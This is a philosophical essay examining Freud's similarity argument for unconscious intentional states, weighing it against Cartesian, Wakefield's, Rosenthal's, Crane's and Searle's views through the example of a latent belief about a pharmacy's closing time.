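One can support the likeness premise by comparing her latent state at three o'clock with a conscious thought that the pharmacy closes at six. The same notice could have caused either, and either can make her leave early if she wants her prescription. Each also combines with her other beliefs. Suppose an email at four o'clock warns staff that roadworks have added a quarter of an hour to the bus journey, and she leaves at five past five instead. The news about the buses has combined with the closing time much as it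 would have if she had consciously worked out when to go.

Likeness in content is more of a problem. If the likeness premise is that her latent state has the content that the pharmacy closes at six, it already implies that the state is about something. The conclusion then follows without the kind premise, but no Cartesian will accept the likeness premise. Freud's point that the categories of conscious life apply to latent states does not solve this problem. As Wakefield notes, a thoroughgoing Cartesian can agree that people describe these brain states in mental terms, but say that they do so only because the states tend to produce conscious ones.

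We can avoid the difficulty by first describing the state without saying what it represents. The notice produced it, and a notice with a different hour would have produced a different state. It makes her leave early only while she still has a prescription to collect. Mill and James could accept all of this. The claim that a state with such causes and effects is *about* the pharmacy's hours is then part of the kind premise, and most of the argument depends on that premise.

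### Likeness as evidence and likeness as nature

The kind premise is a claim about what being intentional consists in. Freud's texts also suggest the weaker claim that latent states' likeness to conscious ones is a good sign that they are intentional, whatever being intentional consists in. On this reading, the argument needs only the premise that if one of two states organised in the same way is intentional, the other probably is too.

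An argument from similarity is never conclusive. A forged banknote may resemble a genuine one in paper, ink and design, and may buy just as much bread, but it is not legal tender, because the central bank did not issue it. A Cartesian will say that a state without consciousness likewise fails to be intentional, however closely it resembles a conscious one. But everyone knows the rule that excludes the forgery, and nobody has a comparable rule for intentional states, so the Cartesian needs to give some reason for thinking that consciousness plays this role. Without one, the similarity is some evidence that latent states are intentional, and closer similarity is stronger evidence.

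If the modest reading succeeds, then at three o'clock the woman probably believed something about the pharmacy, and the actuality claim is probably false. The modest reading gives little reason to reject the accessibility claim or the subject claim, since all the evidence comes from states that a conscious person could bring to mind.

On the strong reading of the kind premise, a state with the right organisation is intentional for that reason alone. The premises then entail the conclusion. The strong reading would also refute the subject claim if something without any experience could have states with that organisation. It would similarly refute the accessibility claim, unless being able to become conscious is part of the organisation. But the pharmacy and umbrella cases cannot establish the kind premise. They show how certain states behave, and a Cartesian can accept this while denying that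 such behaviour is enough to make a state intentional.

### Other minds and a second consciousness

Freud defends something like the modest reading in *Das Unbewusste* by comparing it with our knowledge of other people. Each of us is directly acquainted only with his own consciousness, and we attribute consciousness to others by analogy because it makes sense of what they say and do. People once extended the analogy to animals, plants and the whole of nature, but it became less reliable the less these things resembled us. Freud says psychoanalysis requires only that we apply the same inference to ourselves. When I notice behaviour of my own that I cannot connect with the rest of my mental life, I should judge it as if it belonged to someone else and explain it by that person's mental life.

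Freud himself raises an objection to this comparison. We infer consciousness in other people, so if the umbrella patient treats his own behaviour as another person's, he should conclude that a second consciousness in him remembers the order. James had suggested something similar about skilled action. If this is right, the supposedly unconscious states are conscious after all.

Freud replies that a consciousness whose owner knows nothing of it is hardly worth discussing, and that anyone who objects to unconscious mental states should not accept an unconscious consciousness. This reply assumes that both consciousnesses belong to the patient. James could say that the second consciousness has its own subject, who knows about the doctor's order.

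A better reply is that the latent processes an analyst infers are largely independent of one another. Anyone who posits a second consciousness to explain them would therefore have to posit a third, a fourth, and perhaps an endless series, all unknown to the person and to each other. Stored knowledge makes the view even less plausible, because it would be extravagant to suppose that a second consciousness in the woman spends the afternoon thinking about a pharmacy.

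Freud thinks his strongest reply is that some latent processes have features quite unlike those of consciousness. This reply is awkward for him because he uses these differences to conclude that the processes are not conscious, but elsewhere he concludes that latent processes are mental because they resemble conscious ones.

Doctors had also described patients with "double consciousness", who alternated between two personalities. In his 1912 paper, Freud prefers to say that such a patient's mental activities have split into two groups and that the same consciousness turns to one and then the other. He calls this a shifting of consciousness, not a splitting.

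### Wakefield's reconstruction

Freud never says clearly why similarity in organisation should make a state mental. In the *Introduction* to *Freud and Philosophy of Mind* (2018), Wakefield argues that a philosophical answer is scattered through Freud's writings and that a reader can assemble it by filling some gaps. Wakefield starts from two objections that Freud faced. The semantic objection is that "unconscious mental state" is a contradiction in terms. The theoretical objection is that, even if the phrase makes sense, consciousness makes a state mental, so no mental state can be unconscious.

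Wakefield answers the semantic objection by comparing "mental" with "water", as Kriegel does in his reading of Brentano. The comparison relies on the account of such words that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, on which "water" applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of our first samples. Someone who had seen water only as a liquid might have thought that being liquid was part of being water. He would have been wrong, and telling him that ice is water would not have changed what he meant by "water".

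Wakefield thinks "mental" works in the same way. Conscious thoughts, wishes and feelings are our first samples, and the word applies to whatever shares the nature that makes them mental. He calls this "black-box essentialism", because people can use the word without knowing what that nature is. Since the definition does not identify this nature with consciousness, some states that are not conscious could have it too. Freud can therefore accept the ordinary meaning of "mental" and still make a discovery about which states are mental. The definition does not guarantee that he has made one, because the shared nature may turn out to be consciousness itself, in which case the Cartesian is right.

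Freud's answer to the theoretical objection, as Wakefield reconstructs it, begins with Brentano, whose courses Freud attended as a student. Freud took from him the view that conscious states are directed at objects. According to Wakefield, Freud kept the directedness but dropped Brentano's requirement that mental states be conscious. On this view, a conscious thought is mental because it represents something, and the brain can represent things whether or not the person is conscious of them. Wakefield calls this account of the nature of the mental "brain representationality".

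If this is right, consciousness resembles a sense organ. Freud says in *Das Unbewusste* that mental processes are in themselves unconscious, and he compares being conscious of them to perceiving the external world. He extends to the mind Kant's warning that things may not be as we perceive them. On this model, the woman's belief about the pharmacy still exists when she turns to her budget, just as a tree still exists when nobody is looking at it.

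David Livingstone Smith (1999), in *Justification*, also connects Freud's argument to Freud's view of the brain. He says that Freud could have treated the unconscious as a split-off consciousness or as a set of dispositions and remained a dualist, but chose the more radical view that the mind is the brain. This helps to explain why Freud was unimpressed by the objection that a latent memory is merely physical, since on that view a conscious thought is physical too.

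Wakefield's reconstruction answers the charge of contradiction well. It does less for the similarity argument, because it shows that a latent state is mental if it represents something, but the question in the pharmacy case is whether it does. Wakefield acknowledges that Freud never explained how a brain state without consciousness can have content, and he calls this surely the most interesting question of all. He leaves both that question and whether Freud was right for later work.

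### The argument from gaps

Many readers think Freud's main argument is a different one, based on gaps in the data of consciousness. In *Das Unbewusste* he says that ideas occur to us without our knowing where they came from, and that we reach conclusions without knowing how we worked them out. These conscious acts are unintelligible on their own, but they form an order if we insert unconscious acts between them. Freud thinks this gain in meaning and coherence is a perfectly good reason for going beyond what we experience directly. If we can also use the assumption of unconscious acts to influence conscious processes successfully, he regards its truth as proved.

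One of Freud's favourite examples is a Speaker of a parliament who expected a stormy session and opened it by declaring it closed. Freud infers that the Speaker had an unspoken wish for the session to be over. The wish explains both why he made a mistake and why he said "closed" rather than some other word.

Smith calls this the continuity argument, and Wakefield reports that Smith treats it as central. Wakefield agrees that it has a role but denies that it can stand alone. Pointing to a gap in a train of thought does not settle whether unconscious ideas or changes in the nerves fill it, a problem Mill had already exposed in Hamilton's story about Ben Lomond. According to Wakefield, we need an account of what makes something mental before we can ask whether whatever fills the gap is mental.

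Wakefield is right that a gap does not reveal what fills it. But he may underrate the argument if explaining the Speaker's slip by a wish predicts particular facts that no available physiological explanation predicts. We would then have some reason to accept the wish before we had any theory of what makes a state mental, just as people had reason to believe in heredity before they knew about genes. We would lose that reason if someone found a physiological explanation that did as well. Successful treatment is weaker evidence than Freud supposed, because a doctor may help a patient by acting on a false theory. Wakefield discusses the evidence from memory, gaps in reasoning, hypnosis and dreams in *Freud and Philosophy of Mind Volume 2*.

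The argument from gaps mainly supports the existence premise, by showing that something is operating when nothing relevant is conscious. When the explanation depends on what the hidden state would be about, as with the Speaker, the argument also supports the likeness premise. It neither supports nor weakens the kind premise.

### Does the kind premise beg the question?

Freud accused the Cartesian of either begging the question or laying down a convention, and a Cartesian can make the same charge against him. According to the kind premise, consciousness is not what makes a state intentional, but a Cartesian about beliefs denies this. Freud therefore seems to beg the question if he asserts the premise as a truth. If he adopts it as a convention, he hasn't discovered anything about the woman at three o'clock.

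An argument begs the question when nobody would have reason to accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion. An argument can contradict an opponent's view without begging the question. So the kind premise is legitimate if there is some reason to accept it other than the belief that latent states are intentional.

Wakefield's comparison with water supplies this support only if mental states form a natural kind, with a hidden nature for science to discover. Nick Zangwill (2012) complains that philosophers who want to study the mind by the methods of science assume this, and so beg the question of what sort of kinds mental kinds are. Some words do not work as "water" does. Plants count as weeds because gardeners don't want them, and botanists will not find a hidden nature that weeds share. Toothaches also seem to lack a hidden nature, since how a toothache feels appears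 to be the whole of what it is. Beliefs are better candidates, because people care more about what a belief leads someone to do than about how it feels. That makes the assumption reasonable for beliefs, but does not prove it.

Conscious states also offer support, and a Cartesian cannot object to evidence drawn from them. Suppose that at twenty past five the words "the pharmacy closes at six" run through both the woman's mind and a colleague's. The colleague is remembering a line from an old radio advertisement and takes it for nothing more. The two experiences may be very similar, but only the woman believes what the words say. Unlike the colleague, she relies on them in deciding when to leave, would be surprised to find the door locked at half past five, and would give six as the closing time if asked. Her conscious thought is therefore a belief largely because of its organisation.

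This supports part of the kind premise without presupposing that anything unconscious is intentional, but it does not establish the whole premise, for two reasons. First, the line from the advertisement is also about a pharmacy, although the colleague does not believe it, so the example explains what makes a thought a belief better than what makes it about something. Second, consciousness might be necessary for belief, and both women are conscious. If two matches lie in the same room and only one is struck, the striking explains why that one is alight, but it still needs oxygen to burn. Similarly, organisation might turn a conscious thought into a belief but produce no belief without consciousness.

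Even if neither side can prove its claim about what intentional states are, Freud can still ask which classification is more useful. He has four complaints against the Cartesian convention. The one about parallelism matters only to those who accept that doctrine, and the one about overrating consciousness assumes that he is right. His fear that psychologists would have to abandon their subject was more pressing when physiologists could tell them almost nothing about memory. His strongest complaint is that the convention breaks up mental continuities. If we say that the woman believed all afternoon that the pharmacy closes at six, we can work out what she will do if the buses are slow, a colleague offers to collect the prescription, or she learns that the pharmacist is ill. A Cartesian who speaks only of a trace in her brain can make the same predictions, but for now only by asking what someone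 with that belief would do.

This favours the modest reading, on which the argument gives a Cartesian some reason to think that the trace is a belief but does not show that organisation is all there is to being a belief. The reason is stronger the more closely latent states resemble conscious ones, and Freud qualified his claims about the resemblance. In 1915 he said that only some latent states differ from conscious ones solely in lacking consciousness, and in 1923 he said that the two agree in *almost* every respect other than consciousness.

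## How alike conscious and latent states are

Freud claimed that latent states resemble conscious ones in almost every respect except consciousness. We need to know which respects matter and how close the resemblance is. It is natural to compare the woman's latent state with a judgement, meaning a conscious thought in which she takes it to be true that the pharmacy closes at six.

### What would count as likeness

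A judgement and a latent state could resemble each other in content, inferential relations, effects on action, sensitivity to evidence, and structure.

If a woman judges that the pharmacy closes at six, her judgement is true only if it does close then. We can compare the latent state with this judgement, without assuming that the state also has content, by asking when the behaviour it produces would succeed. The state matches the judgement if it makes her set off in time for a six o'clock closing but too late for a five o'clock one. The match must also be specific to the pharmacy, so a state that made her hurry on every errand would not count.

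Judgements lead to other judgements that their contents support, and latent states can do the same. Suppose a woman who has learned that the pharmacy closes at six hears at lunch that the optician keeps the same hours. If she later tells her sister to get to the optician before six, without having thought about when the pharmacy closes, her latent state has played the same role in an inference as a judgement would.

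The woman's conscious and latent states are alike in their effects on action if they lead to the same behaviour when her desires and other beliefs are the same. In the pharmacy case they largely do, except in speech. Berger points out that someone who thinks unconsciously that it is raining may pick up an umbrella but normally cannot say so. The woman can tell a colleague when the pharmacy closes, but doing so makes her think of the closing time, so her belief is no longer latent. Berger doubts that this difference shows anything about what the states are like in themselves. It is still a difference in organisation, because organisation includes a state's effects.

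Latent beliefs seem less responsive to evidence than conscious ones. Suppose that on Monday the woman walks past the pharmacy at half past six, talking on the phone, and sees customers inside. If she had been thinking that the pharmacy closes at six, she would have noticed the conflict. Instead, she may remember the customers, keep her old belief, and leave work early on Tuesday. A new notice on the door would still change her belief. But a latent belief can persist for days alongside contrary evidence, until a question makes the person consider both.

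Finally, a judgement seems to have parts that can recur in other judgements. Someone who can judge that the pharmacy closes at six and the library at eight can also judge that the library closes at six. A latent state would be similar if one part of it could change while the others stayed the same. If the woman hears that the pharmacy has moved to Station Road, she will go there and still leave early, acting on the new location and the old closing time. This is some evidence that her latent state has parts, though a system without separately stored beliefs might behave the same way.

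### Rosenthal on unconscious thoughts

In *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (1986) argues that a state is mental because it has intentional or sensory properties, whether or not it is conscious. He says that unconscious states resemble and differ from one another in these properties in exactly the same ways as conscious states do. For example, the conscious belief that the pharmacy closes at six has the same content as the fear that it does, and is the same type of attitude as the belief that the library closes at eight. On his view, these states resemble and differ from one another in the same ways when they are not conscious.

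Rosenthal uses "conscious" to mean something closer to awareness of a state than to phenomenal consciousness. On his theory, a person's state is conscious if she also thinks, without inferring it, that she is in that state. Many philosophers reject this as an account of experience, but his claim about how alike conscious and latent states are does not depend on it.

Some of his evidence comes from everyday life. We sometimes know what another person thinks or feels before she does. A man's friends may see that he resents his brother's success, and attribute his sarcasm to that resentment, months before he admits it to himself. They use the same concept of resentment they would use if he had told them about it. A Cartesian could reply that the man had felt the resentment all along without attending to it, so the example is weaker evidence about experiences than about stored beliefs.

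Rosenthal also considers the reply that an unconscious belief is only a disposition to have a conscious thought. He objects that such beliefs often affect what people do and even what they consciously think. At least while they do so, he argues, they must be more than dispositions. He thinks that only a wish to protect the Cartesian view would lead anyone to deny this.

That is too quick, because James could agree that a change in the woman's brain, and not just a disposition, gets her out of her chair. Rosenthal's objection shows that something actual causes her to get up, but not how closely it resembles a judgement.

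### What consciousness adds to a thought

In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) accepts that being awake and having thoughts are useful, but concludes that a conscious thought is little more useful to a person than the same thought would be if it were unconscious. If so, a thought could lose its consciousness and keep most of its organisation, which would support the likeness premise.

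Rosenthal's main argument is that thinking is rational because of how the contents of thoughts are related. For example, the thought that it is raining, together with a desire to stay dry, gives someone a reason to take an umbrella. Thoughts and desires also tend to cause one another in ways that follow these relations. According to many theories, a state has its content partly because of such causal tendencies. He concludes that thoughts tend to interact rationally whether or not they are conscious.

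One might object that people need to be conscious of their reasoning to correct it. Edmund Rolls has proposed that a person needs thoughts about the steps in a long chain of reasoning to find a mistake in it. Rosenthal replies that a mistaken step will usually conflict with something else the person believes, and that the conflict itself can lead her to correct the mistake. But the conflict can do this only if the two states interact. When the woman walked past the lit pharmacy, what she saw conflicted with what she believed, but she didn't correct her belief. She might have corrected it if she had been consciously thinking about the closing time.

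Rosenthal accepts that people do sums better when they work through them consciously. He thinks this is because we learn arithmetic by putting its rules into words. Using words makes the reasoning both more efficient and conscious, so consciousness itself need not help. He may be right about what consciousness contributes, but it doesn't matter to the likeness premise whether consciousness or language is responsible for the improvement. If conscious thoughts regularly come with words and unconscious ones do not, the two will differ in what they can do.

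The main argument also assumes that some unconscious thoughts have contents, so it cannot persuade a Cartesian that such thoughts exist. It is more useful to someone who accepts unconscious thoughts and wants to know how closely they resemble conscious ones.

### Experiments on unconscious thought

Rosenthal supports his conclusion with experiments, the most striking by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues. In one that Berger describes, participants had to judge the quality of apartments from a complicated set of features. Some answered immediately, some deliberated first, and others did a demanding but unrelated task before answering. The distracted participants did best. The researchers inferred that this group had kept thinking about the apartments unconsciously.

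Unconscious thought would have much of the organisation of conscious deliberation if it could weigh up a dozen features of an apartment, but the evidence that it can has not held up well. In 2015, a team led by Mark Nieuwenstein ran a large replication with 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction. Their review of earlier studies found the advantage only in those with relatively small samples. Even if the advantage were reliable, the distracted participants might have relied on an impression they had already formed while reading about the apartments.

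Rosenthal also cites the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who studied people as they decided to make a simple movement. A change in the brain called the readiness potential began well before the time they gave for their conscious decision. Rosenthal suggests that this change is the decision itself, which becomes conscious only later. Mill could have said that it is a change in the nerves that leads to a decision, and the timing fits both descriptions. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the readiness potential marks a decision.

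Other experiments use masked priming, in which an experimenter shows a shape too briefly for people to see it consciously and quickly follows it with another image, the mask. Participants say they did not see the shape, and they do no better than chance when asked to identify it. Yet if the shape was a square, they are faster to recognise a square shown afterwards. Berger takes this as evidence that they perceived the first square unconsciously. If so, the perception has an effect that depends on what was shown, but this effect is far more limited than the effects a judgement can have.

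The psychologist Larry Jacoby devised a test that reveals a clearer difference. Participants see a word such as "reason", then must complete the letters "rea" to make any word *except* the one they just saw. When they see "reason" consciously, they mostly avoid writing it. When it appears too briefly, or while their attention is divided, they report seeing no word but tend to write "reason".

The same word therefore has opposite effects, depending on whether people see it consciously. Rosenthal explains that participants are trying to exclude a word they saw, but as far as they know, they did not see one. He concludes that the experiment does not show that intentional action requires conscious decisions. That seems fair, but his explanation also implies that their unconscious perception of "reason" did not combine with the instruction. It lacked an inferential relation that a conscious perception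 would have had.

This does not show that stored beliefs have the same limitation. The participants had never consciously seen the word in these trials, so they had no conscious memory of it. The woman did consciously read the notice, and her belief combines readily with new information about buses or opticians. There is no reason to expect a state that never became conscious to work as well as one that is unconscious because the person is thinking of something else.

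### Crane on conscious and unconscious content

Tim Crane raises a different problem, about the content of ordinary beliefs. In *The Unity of Unconsciousness* (2017), he holds that conscious thoughts generally have more specific and more determinate content than unconscious beliefs, contrary to the usual view that the two can have exactly the same kind of content. He compares unconscious beliefs with conscious thoughts because he thinks that beliefs are never conscious, which the philosopher David Pitt disputes.

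On the usual view, each belief is a separate state with its own content. Crane asks how many beliefs a person has. If beliefs are separate states, there should be a definite number of them, as there is of hairs on someone's head, but it seems absurd to look for one.

Crane also describes three people looking at the Houses of Parliament from Westminster Bridge. Alice is an expert on the British constitution, Bert uses "British" to mean "English", and Carol does not distinguish parliament from government. All three believe that the building is the British Parliament, but they would draw quite different conclusions from this. Crane finds it hard to see what single state they could have in common.

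He proposes that a person has a *worldview*, an unconscious representation of the world as a whole. When we say that Alice believes something, we use a sentence to model one aspect of her worldview. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system was useful in the same way, because it drew attention to how electrons relate to the nucleus and left out the rest. Our claim about Alice can be true even if no separate part of her mind corresponds to the sentence.

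Sometimes no sentence accurately states what a person believes. Crane borrows Daniel Dennett's case of Sam, an art critic who buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam, given the chance to nominate artists for a major prize in complete secrecy, leaves his son out. Perhaps Sam does not believe that his son is a great artist, or perhaps he does and thinks it would be wrong to favour him. Crane suggests that the question of what Sam believes may have no answer, because his dispositions conflict. If Sam asks himself what he thinks and reaches a judgement, he may be settling what he believes rather than discovering what he believed all along.

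Even the woman's belief may be a little indeterminate. The pharmacy might lock its door at six, or it might stop accepting prescriptions at six and lock the door ten minutes later. If she has never considered the difference, perhaps nothing in her latent state determines which of these she believes. She could settle it by thinking about what the notice meant.

Crane's view casts doubt on the likeness premise, but he does not defend the Cartesian view. He accepts that a worldview represents the world even though it is unconscious, because psychologists successfully explain things by appealing to unconscious mental structures and because a worldview has the function of representing how things are. Someone could therefore accept the similarity argument's conclusion while denying that latent and conscious states have the same kind of content.

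The existence premise would also need rewording, because it refers to *a state* that persists between conscious thoughts, whereas on Crane's view a feature of the woman's whole system of beliefs persists. This does not affect the comparison of effects on action, since Crane agrees that what we believe forms a network of causes and dispositions. He also says that, for many parts of a worldview, a single sentence is a good model. The woman's belief about the pharmacy is probably such a part, because nearly everything she would say or do about its closing time fits the sentence "The pharmacy closes at six."

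Majeed, in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, doubts that conscious thoughts are much more determinate than beliefs. He argues that Crane's contrast between the two depends on the idea that we mostly think in words, because Crane says putting a belief into words makes it more definite. Majeed accepts that words often run through our minds, but it does not follow that our thoughts consist of words. A chess player planning an attack or a mechanic looking for a fault may not use words at all. Majeed concludes that if unconscious beliefs are indeterminate, conscious thoughts probably are too.

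The pharmacy case supports him. If the words "the pharmacy closes at six" run through the woman's mind, her conscious thought does not specify whether the door is locked at six or ten minutes later, and neither did her latent belief. Crane may still be right that consciously asking a further question can make her belief more definite, but merely having the thought does not. Latent and conscious states could then be alike in content, though the content of both would be less precise than philosophers usually assume.

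### Freud's different laws

Freud thought that some unconscious states work quite differently from conscious ones. Near the end of *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, he writes that "the laws of unconscious activity differ widely from those of the conscious", soon after remarking that the thoughts behind a dream do not differ from the products of ordinary conscious activity.

The two statements are consistent because they are about different stages of a dream. In Freud's account, a train of thought from the day remains partly active during sleep and is at first still preconscious. During the night it becomes connected with a repressed tendency from childhood, which disguises and distorts it. It comes under the laws of the system Freud calls the Unconscious only after that.

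In *Das Unbewusste*, Freud says that contradictory wishes exist side by side in the unconscious system, and that its processes have no relation to time and little to reality. If he is right, repressed states lack much of what makes judgements rational, because they persist despite contrary evidence and alongside states that contradict them.

The likeness premise is much more plausible for states that a person can readily recall than for repressed ones. Crane thinks philosophers misread Freud when they credit him with discovering unconscious states of the same kind as conscious ones. On his reading, Freud's real contribution was to describe an unconscious with its own rules. This is a good description of what Freud says about repressed states, but it leaves out his preconscious states, which he thought were very like conscious ones. The similarity argument relies mainly on these preconscious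 states.

Wakefield gives a further reason not to rest the argument on repression. An idea forced out of consciousness might cease to exist, or leave only a physical disposition behind, so we cannot tell from repression alone whether what remains is mental.

Brentano would probably have said that the difference in laws excludes repressed states from the argument altogether, since he required any unconscious mental act to explain its effects by laws like those of conscious thought. Freud could reply that his unconscious does have laws, which he had worked out from dreams, and that an explanation can be testable even if its laws are unfamiliar. The strength of this reply depends on how well psychoanalysts can predict what a repressed state will do. If they can explain any behaviour equally well after the event, Brentano's objection is justified.

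A state can also be about something without being rational. People have conscious daydreams in which the dead are alive or they themselves are in two places at once, yet the daydreams are about particular people and places. A repressed wish might resemble a daydream more than a judgement. Freud's patient who vomits because of the idea that she is pregnant may be an example. The idea does not respond to evidence as a belief should, but it explains why she has this symptom rather than another. So repressed states could be intentional even though they follow different laws. But the difference weakens the similarity argument for their intentionality, so a defender needs evidence from the particular case.

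### Idle memories and memories in use

Even an easily recalled belief may resemble a judgement only some of the time. At twenty past five, the woman's belief about the pharmacy makes her leave, perhaps without coming to mind, and we can observe how it works. At three o'clock it has no obvious effect on her, so it is harder to say what it is like then.

Freud left open what form an idea takes while it is latent. The brain might store something with parts corresponding to the pharmacy, closing and six o'clock. Or it might store only a changed set of connections, from which it constructs the thought when the woman needs it, much as a pianist can improvise in a composer's style without having every piece she might play stored in her head. If memory works in this second way, the woman's latent memory might lack the structure of a judgement, although it can produce one.

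The idle memory may still share some organisation with a judgement. At three o'clock it is already true that she would leave earlier if she heard the buses were slow. Conscious judgements are also organised partly by the effects they would have. When she consciously thinks that the pharmacy closes at six, she draws very few of the conclusions she could draw from it. Most of its relations to her other beliefs remain possibilities, as they do when she is thinking about the budget.

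Still, a conscious judgement is an event occurring at the time. An idle memory resembles it only in what it would do if activated, so a Cartesian can more easily describe the memory as a mere capacity. Rosenthal seems to recognise this, since he claims only that unconscious states must be more than dispositions when they affect us. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* argues, along Freudian lines, that some unconscious beliefs are occurrent and not merely dispositional.

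We might argue that whatever makes the woman leave at twenty past five was already there at three, and so was already a belief. It is reasonable to think it was there at three, since nothing happened in between to teach her the closing time again. But a thing can persist while its features change, as water does when a pond freezes, so what was there at three may not yet have been a belief. To conclude that it was, we also have to accept that a belief can consist largely in what a person is disposed to think and do. That is plausible because people ordinarily say that someone asleep knows her own address, but a Cartesian who thinks only occurrences can be about things will reject it.

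The best support for the likeness premise therefore comes from beliefs that the person once held consciously, can easily recall, and is now using without thinking of them. The woman's belief meets all of these conditions if she leaves at twenty past five with her mind still on the budget. At three o'clock it is less like a judgement, because she is not yet using it. The umbrella patient's memory of the doctor's order also affects what he does, but, unlike her belief, it is cut off from his other thoughts, and he cannot use it to explain his behaviour.

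## Searle's objection: how an unconscious state can represent in one way and not another

Searle agrees with Freud that the woman believed all afternoon that the pharmacy closes at six. He also thinks we speak literally when we say that a sleeping person believes something. But he rejects the kind premise. He thinks a latent state is about something only because it can cause conscious thoughts, however closely its organisation resembles theirs.

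Searle's thesis, which he calls the connection principle, is that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. His main target in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) was cognitive science, where linguists and psychologists often explain speech and vision by rules and inferences that nobody could become aware of. Searle thinks there are no such mental states, only mechanisms in the brain and the functions they serve. He set out the argument again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he also applied it to Freud.

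### Aspectual shape

Searle begins by comparing his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, when he is not thinking about it, with the fatty sheath around his nerve fibres. Neither is conscious, and his mental life depends on both, so he wants to know why only the belief is mental.

Part of his answer is that the belief represents the tower in a particular way. A person can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without believing that the tallest iron structure built in France before 1900 is in the French capital, although these are the same structure and city. Someone who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Searle calls the way a state represents its object its aspectual shape, and he thinks every intentional state has one. The woman's belief represents a certain shop as the pharmacy, not as the oldest shop in the street.

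The aspect must also matter to the subject. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom, and we could describe it as calculating the size of the rocks in its path. But the valley does not appear to the water in any way. Searle says that the water has only "as-if" intentionality, and that if this were enough for a mind, everything would have one.

### The argument for the connection principle

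Searle's argument has seven steps:

1. Genuine intentionality is different from as-if intentionality.
2. Unconscious intentional states are genuinely intentional.
3. Every genuinely intentional state has an aspectual shape.
4. Facts about behaviour and neurons, described as such, do not add up to an aspectual shape.
5. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except neurons and their activity.
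6. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only as a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. So when we call a brain state an unconscious belief, we are saying that it can cause conscious thoughts with the right aspectual shape.

Steps 2 to 5 seem to contradict one another. A man in dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and his belief represents Denver in a particular way. Yet while he sleeps there is nothing in his head except neurons, which have no aspectual shape. Searle resolves this by treating the belief as a capacity. Poison in a bottle is poisonous even when it isn't poisoning anyone, because it would harm a person who drank it. Similarly, the sleeping man's brain is in a state that would make him think of Denver as the capital of Colorado if he woke up and someone asked him.

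This is close to James's account of stored knowledge as a predisposition, except that Searle is willing to call the predisposition a belief. Searle thinks the old dispute over whether unconscious mental states exist was largely about words. Suppose a man with chronic back pain sleeps soundly until his back wakes him. We can say that the pain continued while he slept, or that only a condition of his nerves continued and the pain began when he woke. Searle thinks both describe the same facts.

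Searle thinks Freud went wrong by supposing that latent states keep the aspectual shape they have when conscious, as fish keep their shape below the surface. He asks what in the brain, besides neurons, could have that aspectual shape, and finds it hard to read Freud's answer as anything but dualism. This reading seems unfair, because Freud could say that a state's aspectual shape is a feature of how the brain is organised. Whether he is entitled to say so depends on step 4.

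### Water, H2O and Quine

A thirsty man goes to the tap. Anything he does to get water is also a way of getting H2O, so his going there does not show whether he wants it under the aspect of water or of H2O. We could ask him, and he might say that he wants water but not H2O. Searle replies that this answer helps only if we already know what he means by "water" and "H2O".

The way a state combines with a person's other states does distinguish between two ways of representing the same thing, so this argument at first looks too quick. If the man knows no chemistry, he will ignore a bottle labelled "H2O" and go on looking for a tap. If the woman hears that the oldest shop in the street is closing early, she will not hurry unless she knows that it is the pharmacy. But these tests take the contents of the other states for granted, including the man's understanding of labels. We also have to explain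 what gives all of his states, taken together, their contents.

Searle relies here on W. V. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The natural translation is "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so is a stage in the life of a rabbit. To find out which is meant, the linguist might point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. But she must first decide which of their expressions means "is the same as", and she could translate that expression as "belongs to the same life as" instead. With enough adjustments of this kind, "rabbit stage" will fit everything the speakers say and do. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

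Searle accepts this conclusion for a zombie, a creature that behaves as we do but is never conscious. We could build one that looks for water and says it does not want H2O, but nothing about it would settle what it meant by either word. Its states would have no definite aspectual shape, so they would not be intentional. Searle thinks people are different. When he speaks of rabbits, he means rabbits and not stages of them, so facts about his behaviour cannot be all there is to what he means.

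Quine's example therefore supports Searle's objection more strongly than the example of water. A desire for water combines with other states differently from a desire for H2O, but a thought about rabbits combines with other states in the same way as a thought about rabbit stages, provided that we reinterpret enough of those other states.

### Why organisation might not be enough

Suppose a zombie has a state organised exactly like the woman's belief, with the same causes and effects. If Searle is right, her belief has a determinate content, since it is about a pharmacy, but the zombie's state is no more about a pharmacy than about a stage in the history of a pharmacy. The strong reading of the kind premise, which says that the right organisation is enough to make a state intentional, would then be false.

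The modest reading, which treats likeness only as evidence, withstands Searle's objection better because he agrees that the woman's latent state is intentional. He would only add that the likeness is good evidence because states organised this way, in people like her, can usually cause the corresponding conscious thoughts.

Quine's argument is about behaviour, so Searle needs a further argument to exclude facts about the brain. He imagines a "brain-o-scope" that shows us, from the firing of a man's neurons, that he wants water and not H2O. Searle points out that we would still be inferring the desire from the firing, using some law, and that a description of neurons in neural terms is not yet a description of a desire. That is true, but it does not show that the desire is anything more than the neurons' activity. A description of how a gas's molecules move does not mention temperature either,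 yet the gas's temperature consists in that movement.

Searle also holds that the behaviour of neurons causes conscious thoughts, which are themselves features of the brain. An observer who looked at the neurons one by one would find no aspectual shape in either a conscious brain or a sleeping one. Searle must therefore say that the shape appears at a higher level of description when the person is conscious. He needs a reason to think that no other higher-level feature of the brain, such as its organisation, could supply it.

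### What "accessible in principle" means

The woman's belief easily satisfies the connection principle. Freud's umbrella patient cannot recall the doctor's order, but Searle, who discusses a similar case of hypnosis, would count his memory of it as an intentional state too. In Searle's view, a state can keep its capacity to cause conscious thoughts even when repression or brain damage prevents it from doing so, just as poison in a stoppered bottle is still poisonous. He calls such states "shallow unconscious". He denies that there are any "deep unconscious" states, which would be inaccessible to consciousness even in principle.

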